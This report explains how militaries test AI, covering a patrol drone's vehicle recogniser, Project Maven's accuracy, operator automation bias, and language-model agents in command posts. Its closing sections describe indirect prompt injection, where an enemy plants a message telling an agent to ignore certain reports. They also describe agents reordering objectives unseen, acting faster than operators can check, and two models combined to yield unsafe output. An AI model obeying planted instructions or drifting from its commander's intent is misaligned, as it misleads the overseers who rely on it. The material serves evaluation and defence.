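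Developers can find gaps in a set of images by counting how many show each combination of conditions. The drone's operating limits list twelve types of military vehicle. With two backgrounds, high or low sun, and nets or no nets, that makes 96 combinations, and even a set of 20,000 images may have none for some of them. The developers can film the missing combinations, or the army can narrow the operating limits. Too many images of one object can also cause false detections. The guidebook calls this "giraffing", after models that detected giraffes in pictures without any because giraffes were so common in their training data.

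Developers may fill gaps in their data with synthetic images. A model picks up patterns that nobody chose, so what it learns from synthetic images carries over to real ones only if both contain those patterns. The guidebook suggests running principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which data vary, on the real and synthetic images separately and comparing the results. Very different results suggest a fault in how the developers made the synthetic images, but similar results are weaker evidence that the images are sound, because the model may rely on a detail that the comparison misses.

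Overlap between training and test images can inflate a score more than any of these faults. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, but which data they choose matters more than how much. If a random fifth of all frames goes to the test set, a lorry filmed in 600 frames will appear in about 120 test frames and 480 training frames, so the recogniser is tested on a lorry it was trained on. Testers should instead divide the images by site and flight. A test set can also be too different from the training data. New villages in the same district make a fair test, whereas the recogniser would fail on a snow-covered city, and that failure would reveal little about how well it works in the district.

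Testers need access to the data to do any of this. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts with suppliers did not secure the rights. American testers also had few official standards to apply. Pentagon policy requires that the data behind a model be verified and validated, but the February guidebook noted that no official guidance yet explained how to comply.

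### Testing the model on its own

Before scoring the recogniser, testers need to know what its developers rewarded during training. The Department of Defense's February guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contract rewards only a high probability of detection. Training then pushes the detector towards false alarms, perhaps so many that no unit can use it. A contract that paid only for finding military vehicles would push the drone towards false alarms in the same way.

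The testers then score the recogniser on held-out images and change one condition at a time. It must miss no more than 1 military vehicle in 20 and falsely mark no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000.

| Test images | Missed, of 400 military vehicles | Falsely marked, of 3,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| New sites, same district and camera | 12 | 0 |
| Haze, visibility 5 to 6 km | 16 | 1 |
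| Replacement camera | 20 | 2 |
| Neighbouring district | 28 | 9 |

Only the results for new sites show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the recogniser meets both requirements. In the neighbouring district it fails both, missing 7 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marking 3 of every 1,000 civilian ones. In haze and with the new camera, its error rates were at or below the limits, but the tests included too few vehicles to rule out true rates above them. Pooling all four rows would give a miss rate of under 5 per cent and hide the failure in the neighbouring district.

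Testers can simulate some changed conditions by editing images, for example by adding grey haze. This is cheap, but real haze also softens edges and changes colours with distance, so testers need some real hazy images to compare with the edited ones.

Another test, called metamorphic testing, alters an image slightly to see whether the answer changes. If a recogniser identifies a tractor in a picture, it should not identify a tank when the picture is dimmed or turned by a few degrees. Because the test checks only whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way, it works even on images without labels. However, a recogniser that mistakes the tractor for a tank in every version would pass. Engineers use "robust" to mean either this kind of stability or acceptable performance in the worst case, so testers should state which they measured.

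Mathematical proof could replace some of these trials if the recogniser were much smaller. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, but notes that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters.

The recogniser also shows a confidence figure beside each box. To check these figures, testers group the boxes by confidence and count how many in each group were right. If 1,000 boxes have a confidence of about 95 per cent and only 850 are right, the recogniser is overconfident. Developers can often correct this by using a separate set of images to rescale the figures, without changing the ranking of the vehicles.

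Confidence figures that are accurate on the test set may be badly wrong in the field. Suppose half the vehicles in the test set are military, and those marked as military with 90 per cent confidence are military 90 per cent of the time. In traffic where 1 vehicle in 100 is military, the same marks would be right only about 8 per cent of the time, because the ratio of false marks to correct ones would be 99 times as high. The developers should therefore calibrate the confidence figures to the district's own traffic or leave them off the display.

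When a buyer cannot query the model by itself, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system for typical machine-learning failures, such as a large change in output after a small change in input. Such tests cost more and make faults harder to trace, so the contract should give government testers access to the model from the start. Without that access, they have to rely on the supplier's own scores, as War on the Rocks says the Pentagon usually does.

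### Putting the recogniser in the drone

A recogniser that passed on the developer's computer may fail in the drone, where it shares power, cooling and a radio link with other systems. The Department of Defense's February guidebook advises engineers to finish testing the model alone, make sure the host system is stable, and then integrate the two in stages, testing after each one. They might start with a digital simulation of the drone, then use real hardware with simulated input, then a prototype and a pre-production drone.

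The most useful test at this stage is a replay, in which testers feed recorded video through the drone's own computer, link and display, and compare the boxes with those from the model-only test. Because the images are the same, any difference must come from the drone. If the boxes reach the screen 0.4 seconds after the video, a lorry travelling at 54 km/h will have moved 6 metres, so its box may appear around the car behind it. Testers also need to check the position sent to headquarters separately. An error of 1 degree in the camera's angle shifts the reported position of an object 800 metres away by about 14 metres, which could place an army truck at the house beside it.

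Conditions are usually easier in the workshop than in the air. On a hot afternoon the computer may skip frames because it has slowed down to avoid overheating, so testers should repeat the replay with the drone hot, its battery low and its link weak.

The small program that hides the boxes outside the operating limits also needs testing at this stage. It is a simple form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a model and switches to a more dependable fallback when the model may be unreliable. The guidebook recommends that testers confirm that the monitor recognises bad conditions, that it switches in time, that the fallback works, and that the parts do not cause new faults when combined. For example, if visibility hovers around 5 km, the boxes may flicker on and off every second. The drone's fallback is an operator searching by eye, so testers must also check whether the operator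 is ready to take over.

A hazard analysis done before any flight can find faults that would not show up in any single part. The September guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for control actions that could cause harm. For each action, they ask what would happen if the controller did not take it, took it when it should not, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or too late. For example, if the drone's "hide boxes" command came late, worthless boxes would stay on the screen in fog, and if it lasted too long, the operator would still be without the boxes' help after the fog had cleared.

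The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study in which a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. In some cases the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might not have been safe. The case shows that standard safety approval can miss many problems when a neural network flies the aircraft. The number of issues found is not a measure of accidents prevented, because the method does not estimate probabilities and its results depend on who carries it out.

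### Checking a simulation against live runs

Testers can fly the drone in a simulator thousands of times, including on flights that would be too dangerous or expensive to make in reality. The Department of Defense's September guidebook says simulation should complement live testing but never replace it, and recommends that testers compare simulated results with data from physical tests. They need to make that comparison separately for each condition in which they want to rely on the simulator.

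Suppose the simulator predicts that the recogniser will detect 94 per cent of netted vehicles under low sun, the combination that looked hardest in the earlier four-run experiment. The testers fly 75 live runs that match the simulated ones in vehicle type, netting, height and angle of the sun. The recogniser detects the vehicle in 60 of them, or 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 70 to 87 per cent. If the true rate were 94 per cent, a result this poor would occur about once in 30,000 such tests. The simulator therefore cannot replace live trials of netted vehicles under low sun, though it may still be accurate for bare vehicles at noon.

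Even if the live result had matched the simulator's, it would not have ruled out a detection rate far below the 95 per cent that the army requires. If the recogniser had detected 69 of the 75 vehicles, the interval would have run from about 84 to 96 per cent, which includes the simulator's 94 per cent but also much lower rates. Both intervals assume independent runs, so they would be wider if the testers had flown all 75 at a few sites.

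The 15 missed vehicles are the best clue to what the simulator gets wrong. Testers can recreate each miss in the simulator and look for what differs. Perhaps the simulator draws nets as flat cloth, while real nets cast broken shadows. Once the developers fix the difference, the testers need new live runs, because a simulator adjusted to fit the old 75 runs will match them. They also can't judge the simulator by how realistic it looks, because trained models can react to features that people would consider irrelevant, as the Department of Defense's February guidebook warns.

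According to the February guidebook, a simulation may also miss important failures unless it runs the actual software on its intended processor and operating system. Some software works properly only at normal speed, so running it faster makes the simulation less realistic. At normal speed, 10,000 half-hour flights would take one computer about 208 days, or 50 computers about four days. A programme planning such a test has to buy the computers, and the right to use the supplier's software on them, well in advance.

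A simulator that gets failure rates wrong can still help testers find faults. They can use a fast, crude simulation to look for conditions that cause trouble, a more detailed simulation to check those conditions, and live flights to check the detailed simulation. If the crude simulation raises a false alarm, the testers lose only a little time. But they cannot conclude that the drone is safe in conditions where the simulation shows no fault.

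### Live trials

Live trials test whether the whole drone meets its requirements where units will fly it. Testers place military vehicles at new sites, let ordinary traffic pass, and post observers on the ground to record every vehicle. Without that record, nobody would know which vehicles the recogniser missed. The drone should also store its original video, so that engineers can replay a failure through the model alone and see whether the fault lies in the model, the computer or the link. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense asks testers to specify such recording equipment early in development, because it may be difficult to add to a finished drone.

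A trial can make a system look better than it is. If testers plan 60 flights and cancel the 15 on hazy mornings, they have tested the drone only in clear weather, so they should publish the number of flights planned as well as the number flown. The choice of crew also matters. When testers assess training, the guidebook calls for typical military users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

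Discarding runs after a test can also raise the score. In the matched runs above, 60 detections in 75 runs gave a score of 80 per cent. If officials later declared five of the failures invalid because the nets "were not standard", the score would rise to 60 in 70, or 86 per cent. Before the first flight, testers should write down what makes a run invalid, and they should apply that rule to successes as well as failures.

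Scripted trials measure how well the drone does what the planners expected. The guidebook also recommends setting aside resources for free play, in which the people and machines don't follow a script. Free play is a poor way to measure a failure rate because the conditions keep changing, but it may reveal, for example, that two drones over the same road report one lorry as two.

The September guidebook also describes tests that mix real and simulated equipment. For example, a real drone could fly over an empty road while software adds a column of tanks to its video. This tests the radio link and the headquarters under load without the cost of fielding real tanks, but the simulated tanks are only as realistic as the software that generates them.

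### Testing against an enemy

Testing on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to performance against an enemy who looks for a weakness and then exploits it repeatedly. Suppose the recogniser misses 4 per cent of military vehicles, until fighters find a way of parking and netting their vehicles that makes it miss 70 per cent of them. If they use it for half their vehicles, the overall miss rate rises to 37 per cent, even though the drone is unchanged.

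| Enemy action | Test | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hides vehicles | Soldiers choose their own hiding places on live runs | Misses, counted separately from ordinary traffic |
| Deceives the recogniser | A red team builds decoys and disguises from local materials | False marks, and how many the operator catches |
| Jams the video link | Engineers weaken the link step by step on a closed range | Whether the display gives a warning before the boxes go astray |
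| Poisons the training data | Testers compare the recogniser with one trained only on images of known origin | Unexplained differences on particular vehicles |

Decoys, painted patterns and interference with the video are outside the drone's operating limits, so the recogniser does not have to work against them, but the crew must notice when it has stopped working. Deception may be more dangerous than hiding, because fighters who make a farm lorry look military could trick the army into killing civilians.

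A red team tries to make the drone fail and changes its methods after each attempt. It may combine tricks that the test plan lists separately, or attack something the plan leaves out, such as the procedure for loading new software. The team should be independent of the developer and free to choose what to attack. Its findings are hard to express as a failure rate, because 40 failed attacks by one team do not predict whether a better team would succeed. A more informative record covers what the team knew, how long it had, what it spent and how soon it first succeeded. An attack that took two days and a few tins of paint is an urgent problem, while one that needed the recogniser's source code and six months may be tolerable.

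Attacks developed on stored images also need to be tested outdoors. A pattern that fools the recogniser on a screen may not work when it is muddy, half in shadow and 500 metres away. A disguise can also fail on the screen but work in the field, so a red team that tests only on stored images may overstate or understate how easily the recogniser is fooled.

After the developers fix a weakness, a different red team should look for a way around the fix, because the first team may keep using its old method. The Department of Defense's September guidebook recommends that red teams continue their attacks after a system enters service. American guidance on cyberattacks was less complete, because the February guidebook left AI-specific cyber risks to another guide that had not yet appeared.

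### How accurate is Maven?

The public accuracy figures for Project Maven, the best-known military recogniser, show why a score needs a description of the test behind it. Maven's software first went to combat zones in late 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, describes early use in Somalia, where special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, and during one raid it detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

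The two accounts may concern different deployments, but both could be true of the same software. Kraus's figure measures precision, which can be low even when accuracy is high.

The latest public comparison with people dates from 2024. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to War on the Rocks, which reports the figures second-hand. The article does not give the types of object, the weather or the number of objects. With 100 objects each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 50 to 69 per cent for Maven and 76 to 90 per cent for the analysts, so the difference would be clear. With 20 objects each and nearly the same scores, the intervals would overlap widely.

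Even if the gap was real, it would not mean that analysts should work without Maven. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Software that is right 60 per cent of the time may be valuable for images that nobody would otherwise look at, but it is much less suitable for replacing an analyst who is already watching.

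Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but the public evidence measures staffing and use, not accuracy. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts "improved dramatically". Its most striking figure comes from the corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image recognition, put the number of active users at 20,000, more than double the January figure. These figures show that the system saves staff and that units want it, but both could be true even if its image recognition were inaccurate.

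Outsiders have little chance of finding out more. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and War on the Rocks argues that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed, widened or reversed. The 2024 figures appear to compare Maven and the analysts working separately, but in practice an analyst is supposed to check what Maven finds, so a new score for the software alone would still not show how well the two perform together.

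## Testing operators together with the system

The patrol drone's operator has to reject the recogniser's wrong marks. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the recogniser marks 1,000 vehicles as military and is wrong about 50 of them. This could happen if it only just met its requirements and about 1 vehicle in 50 were military. Operators who catch 60 per cent of the wrong marks let 20 through. If haste cuts their catch rate to 20 per cent, they let 40 through, but any test of the software alone would give the recogniser the same score in both cases.

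The earlier estimate of one strike on a civilian vehicle every two years assumed that operators confirm only 1 false mark in 20. If they catch 60 per cent of false marks, the same calculation gives four strikes a year, and if they catch 20 per cent, it gives eight. The army cannot know which figure applies until it has tested its operators.

### Why a human check can fail

Many designs assume that a person will step in when the machine is wrong, but testers generally do not check this, according to *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), the record of a conference session in Seoul. People may also overrule a machine that is right. A system whose AI is 95 per cent reliable can do worse than one whose AI is 90 per cent reliable if its operators catch a smaller share of the errors. For example, if operators catch 20 per cent of the first system's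 errors and 70 per cent of the second's, the first lets 40 errors through in every 1,000 cases and the second 30.

Automation bias takes two main forms, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by confirming a box that the recogniser wrongly drew around a farm lorry, and an error of omission by overlooking a tank because the recogniser drew no box around it. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and the same operator can make all three mistakes in one shift.

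Improving the recogniser may make its operators less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose retraining cuts the drone's wrong marks from 50 to 20 in 1,000, but operators relax so much that they catch only 4 of the 20. Most of the improvement would be lost, because they would let 16 through, compared with 20 before retraining and 8 if they had stayed as careful.

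### What to measure

| Measure | On the drone | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of wrong marks that operators reject, and of unmarked military vehicles that they report | Counting only the wrong marks |
| Good advice rejected | Share of correct marks that operators reject | Praising operators who reject almost everything |
| Time to intervene | Seconds from a wrong mark to its rejection | Reporting only the average |
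| Workload | Operators' own ratings, and how well they handle radio calls at the same time | Measuring it only on quiet days |
| Trust | Share of marks accepted in each condition, compared with the recogniser's accuracy there | Only asking operators how much they trust it |

An operator's correction is useful only if it arrives in time, and the Patriot and Vincennes crews had about a minute or less for their final decisions. If headquarters expects a decision within 30 seconds, operators could average 15 seconds and still need more than 30 for 1 wrong mark in 10, and those marks may go through uncorrected. Testers should therefore report the slowest responses as well as the average.

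The standard measures of workload were not designed for AI. Test pilots rate their workload on the Bedford scale, where 1 means insignificant. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) notes that nobody has yet developed a pilot rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook likewise describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as not yet comprehensive or mature. A programme may therefore have to choose its own measures, and should use the same ones in every trial so that it can compare the results.

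Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine more where it is more reliable. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a good way to test this, in which 98 students identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The advice they received was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Someone with well-calibrated trust would follow the advice in clear weather and ignore it in fog. For the drone, suppose 97 per cent of marks are right on bare vehicles under high sun, but only 80 per cent on netted vehicles under low sun. Operators who accept 95 per cent of marks in both conditions trust the recogniser too much on netted vehicles under low sun.

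Testers need to know the recogniser's own accuracy before they can judge this. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, and add that an operator's presence alone does not prove oversight.

### Choosing operators and setting the pace

As in the live trials, the operators should be typical users rather than engineers, and some should have just finished training. A 2020 Department of Defense instruction calls for actual operators to run whole missions during developmental testing, not just operational testing. If the operators find that the boxes hide too much of the vehicle, for example, the developers can still change the display cheaply.

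Operators should get the same briefing that units will get, because what they know about a machine may change how they use it. For *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, researchers told one group that its software was "highly reliable" but not perfect, and another that its software was only "reasonably reliable". Neither group knew the true rates, which were 90 and 65 per cent. If the drone's testers warn operators that the trial contains planted errors, but units get no such warning in service, the trial will probably overstate how many errors operators catch.

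The pace should also match real use. Testers can run the trial once with marks arriving at the normal rate and again with three times as many marks, plus radio calls and a headquarters pressing for reports. Some operators should work a full shift, because a half-hour session cannot show how well someone checks marks after six hours of watching an almost empty road.

### Planting errors

Testers plant errors because real ones are too rare and unpredictable to wait for. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells screeners immediately if the item they found was planted. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

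Planted errors have to look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. The drone's testers can avoid this by using false marks that the recogniser made during developmental testing. These will mostly be on vehicles that are hard to identify. If the testers put boxes around bright red buses, operators would catch nearly all of them, and the result would be a poor guide to how operators perform in service. The ship-avoidance experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* followed the same principle by making machine errors more frequent on harder problems.

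The share of planted errors should also be close to the share expected in service. If half the marks in a trial are wrong, operators will soon start checking all of them, but in service only 1 in 20 might be wrong. At that rate, a trial with 50 planted errors needs 950 correct marks. Testers should plant misses too, by removing the boxes from some military vehicles, or they will learn nothing about errors of omission.

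The army could keep planting errors after the drone enters service, as airports do. The software would then have to reveal each planted error before the operator could send a report, because otherwise a test could cause a real strike.

### Comparing operators with and without AI

A catch rate of 60 per cent may be good or bad, depending on how well operators do without the recogniser. To find out, the testers show the same recorded video to four groups of ten operators. Two groups see the recogniser's boxes and two see plain video. One group in each pair works at the rushed pace. The video contains 950 military vehicles that the recogniser marks correctly, 50 that it misses and 50 civilian vehicles that it marks wrongly, along with other traffic. Each operator watches a tenth of it.

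| Group | Correctly marked military vehicles reported, of 950 | Unmarked military vehicles reported, of 50 | Wrongly marked civilian vehicles reported, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video, normal pace | 570 | 30 | 8 |
| Recogniser, normal pace | 874 | 15 | 20 |
| Plain video, rushed | 430 | 22 | 12 |
| Recogniser, rushed | 920 | 5 | 40 |

At the normal pace, operators with the recogniser report 889 military vehicles, compared with 600 for those without it. But they also report 20 of the 50 wrongly marked civilian vehicles, while operators watching plain video report only 8 of those 50. The recogniser's boxes therefore lead operators to report about 12 civilian vehicles that they would otherwise have left alone. Operators with the recogniser also report half as many of the unmarked military vehicles as those without it, which suggests that they have partly stopped searching for themselves.

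The rushed group with the recogniser reports 925 military vehicles, the most of any group, but its operators are approving almost everything, including 80 per cent of the wrong marks. A commander who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the recogniser works best under pressure.

Each group needs different operators, assigned at random. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An operator who used the recogniser in the morning may therefore still be influenced by it when watching plain video in the afternoon. Reversing the order would also skew the comparison, because operators would have had practice by the time they used the recogniser.

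### How much 50 planted errors can show

Operators who catch 30 of 50 planted errors have a measured catch rate of 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. They might therefore let through as few as 14 or as many as 27 of every 50 wrong marks. The rushed group catches 10 of 50, which gives an interval of about 11 to 33 per cent. The two intervals do not overlap, so 50 errors at each pace are enough to show that rushing operators seriously lowers their catch rate, but not to measure either rate precisely.

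Operators would have to do much better to support the original assumption that they wrongly confirm no more than 1 false mark in 20. They would have to catch every one of 59 planted errors.

Errors shown to the same operator, like vehicles filmed at the same site, are not fully independent trials. With ten operators, five errors each and a correlation of 0.2 between one operator's results, the 50 errors are equivalent to only about 28 independent ones, and the interval for the normal pace widens to about 42 to 76 per cent. If two operators saw 25 errors each, the 50 would be equivalent to only about nine. Testers should therefore add operators before they add errors. This is difficult because, as Helmer and colleagues point out, most programmes can find tens of participants at best.

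### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as its tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice that was randomly right or wrong. The advice supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

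Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the rates include people who sensibly switched to correct advice. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they were right in only 53 per cent of practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

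Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's advice in about 8 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, and the civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of a larger set of trials that includes correct advice.

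The cadets' encouraging result may not be due to their training. They were all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but not for country or year.

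Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful. About half the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe unless the published counts include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

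People relied on AI much more in two simulated drone-warfare experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024). Participants saw eight images in a row for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

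| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. But participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had little way to tell that the robot was guessing. People who were unsure of their own memory might reasonably have considered a second opinion, and participants were less likely to defer to the robot when they felt confident. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was meant to make the decision feel serious, not to reproduce how armed forces identify targets.

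The rates in the West Point and drone-warfare experiments are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. Still, the large difference is probably partly because the cadets could check the aircraft's shape, while Holbrook's participants had only a brief memory to rely on. The drone's operator can make a similar check while the vehicle is clearly visible, but not if the video freezes and leaves only a box and a label. The display should therefore keep a clear picture of the vehicle on screen, and testers should measure catch rates separately for good and poor video.

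### From civilians to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of civilians by arguing that identifying aircraft with a decision aid is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The cadets' results weaken that argument. But cadets are not experienced operators either. They took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

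Training does not always reduce automation bias. The Patriot crews had learned in training to trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that even highly trained airline pilots can rely too much on automation when its interface is poor. Knowing a product well may not help much either. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in calls and emails.

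Experiments on civilians are therefore most useful for deciding what to vary in a military trial, such as the pace, the difficulty of the images and what operators know about the system. They cannot establish how often drone crews will catch the recogniser's mistakes, which may be more or less often than students do. A rate measured on drone crews can also go out of date. If the developers retrain the recogniser and it then makes different mistakes, operators will still be watching for the old ones, and the army will need to test them again.

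## Testing language models and AI agents for military use

The drone's recogniser changes only when its developers retrain it, so the army knows when to test again. An AI agent can change even when nobody touches its software. It can also give two officers different answers to the same question, or draw on sources that its testers never saw. Armed forces are adopting such systems anyway. In June 2026 the US Defense Department launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. According to Richard and colleagues, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Their study examines what evidence could support such a promise.

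### How an agent differs from the recogniser

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a report, translate a message or draft a plan. An agent runs such a model in a loop, where the model picks an action, such as a database search, reads the result and picks the next action.

Suppose the headquarters that receives the drone's reports installs an AI agent to recommend which villages the drone should search next. The agent reads the operators' reports, looks up other sources and keeps notes from one shift to the next.

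A tester can check each box an image recogniser draws against the vehicle inside it, but when a language model recommends which village to search, there may be no single right answer, and a fluent recommendation may rest on an invented fact. War on the Rocks reports that on HalluLens, a test of factual errors, leading models made things up on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. HalluLens does not test military staff work, but the wide range of results shows that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

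The agent can also give different recommendations for the same request, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Errors add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps were right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole run would be free of errors only 82 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, because a misread grid reference at the start can spoil everything that follows.

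An agent's memory also changes its behavior, but more slowly. If the agent notes on Tuesday that a village is quiet, it may recommend fewer searches there on Friday. A rule that requires new tests after every software update would not cover this change, because the software version is the same.

Finally, the agent chooses sources and tools while it runs, so testers cannot list all its inputs in advance. An enemy could plant a message among them telling the reader to ignore reports from the northern villages, and the model might treat this as an instruction instead of information to assess. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking that the message has the right format would not stop it.

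### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

To see how well existing testing methods work for AI agents, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that these practices rely on about the system under test, and concluded that all eight hold less well for agents.

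| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Agents put together new actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They know the kinds of input in advance | Agents choose sources while running |
| Specifiability | The system's connections are fixed | Agents can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
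| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour | Each step depends on earlier ones, so variation builds up |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification covers |
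| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | Agents are opaque, change over time and may act faster than a person can check |

For example, an agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas in a theatre of war, and then propose moving the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

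A change in an agent's objective can be just as hard to detect. An agent may lower a task's priority because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new priorities look the same in both cases, and Richard and colleagues found no settled test to distinguish them.

Combining agents can create faults that none of them has alone. Three agents might produce sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance that each assume a different timetable. Models that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. In one experiment, attackers got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time when they used both together.

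The weak part of an agent's assurance case is the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. An army may complete every required test and get valid results, but still lack a good reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in the field.

This conclusion is well argued, but it does not come from an experiment. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and published descriptions of testing methods, supplemented by a dozen interviews. They did not test an agent in a command post. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The figure of 240 is a count of practices found in the documents, not a measure of how often testers use each one. It is hard to dispute that memory can make old results misleading, but nobody has yet measured how quickly this happens in military use.

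### A worked scenario: tracking ships at sea

One of the study's five command scenarios involves an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports. When it judges that part of the picture is incomplete, it requests more data from particular ships or aircraft. It also preserves the picture when one watch hands over to the next.

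Suppose an AI agent that chooses its own data sources tracks 90 per cent of ships without radar jamming and 80 per cent with it. If the agent used the same sources in both conditions, testers could attribute the drop to jamming. But under jamming it may also have asked for more allied reports and less sonar data, and that choice could have caused some of the drop. To separate the two effects, testers need a record of every source the agent used. They could then repeat the jammed runs using the sources the agent chose without jamming.

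The testers also need their own record of where every ship was. The agent looks for data only where it detects a gap, so its estimate of how complete the picture is would not account for the gaps it missed.

The change of watch causes a different problem. Suppose a contact disappears from radar at night and the agent infers that it was a fishing boat going home. The next officer's display shows a fishing boat but doesn't mark it as a guess. The agent may also use this guess when it decides where to look next. Wiping its memory at each handover would prevent this, but would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

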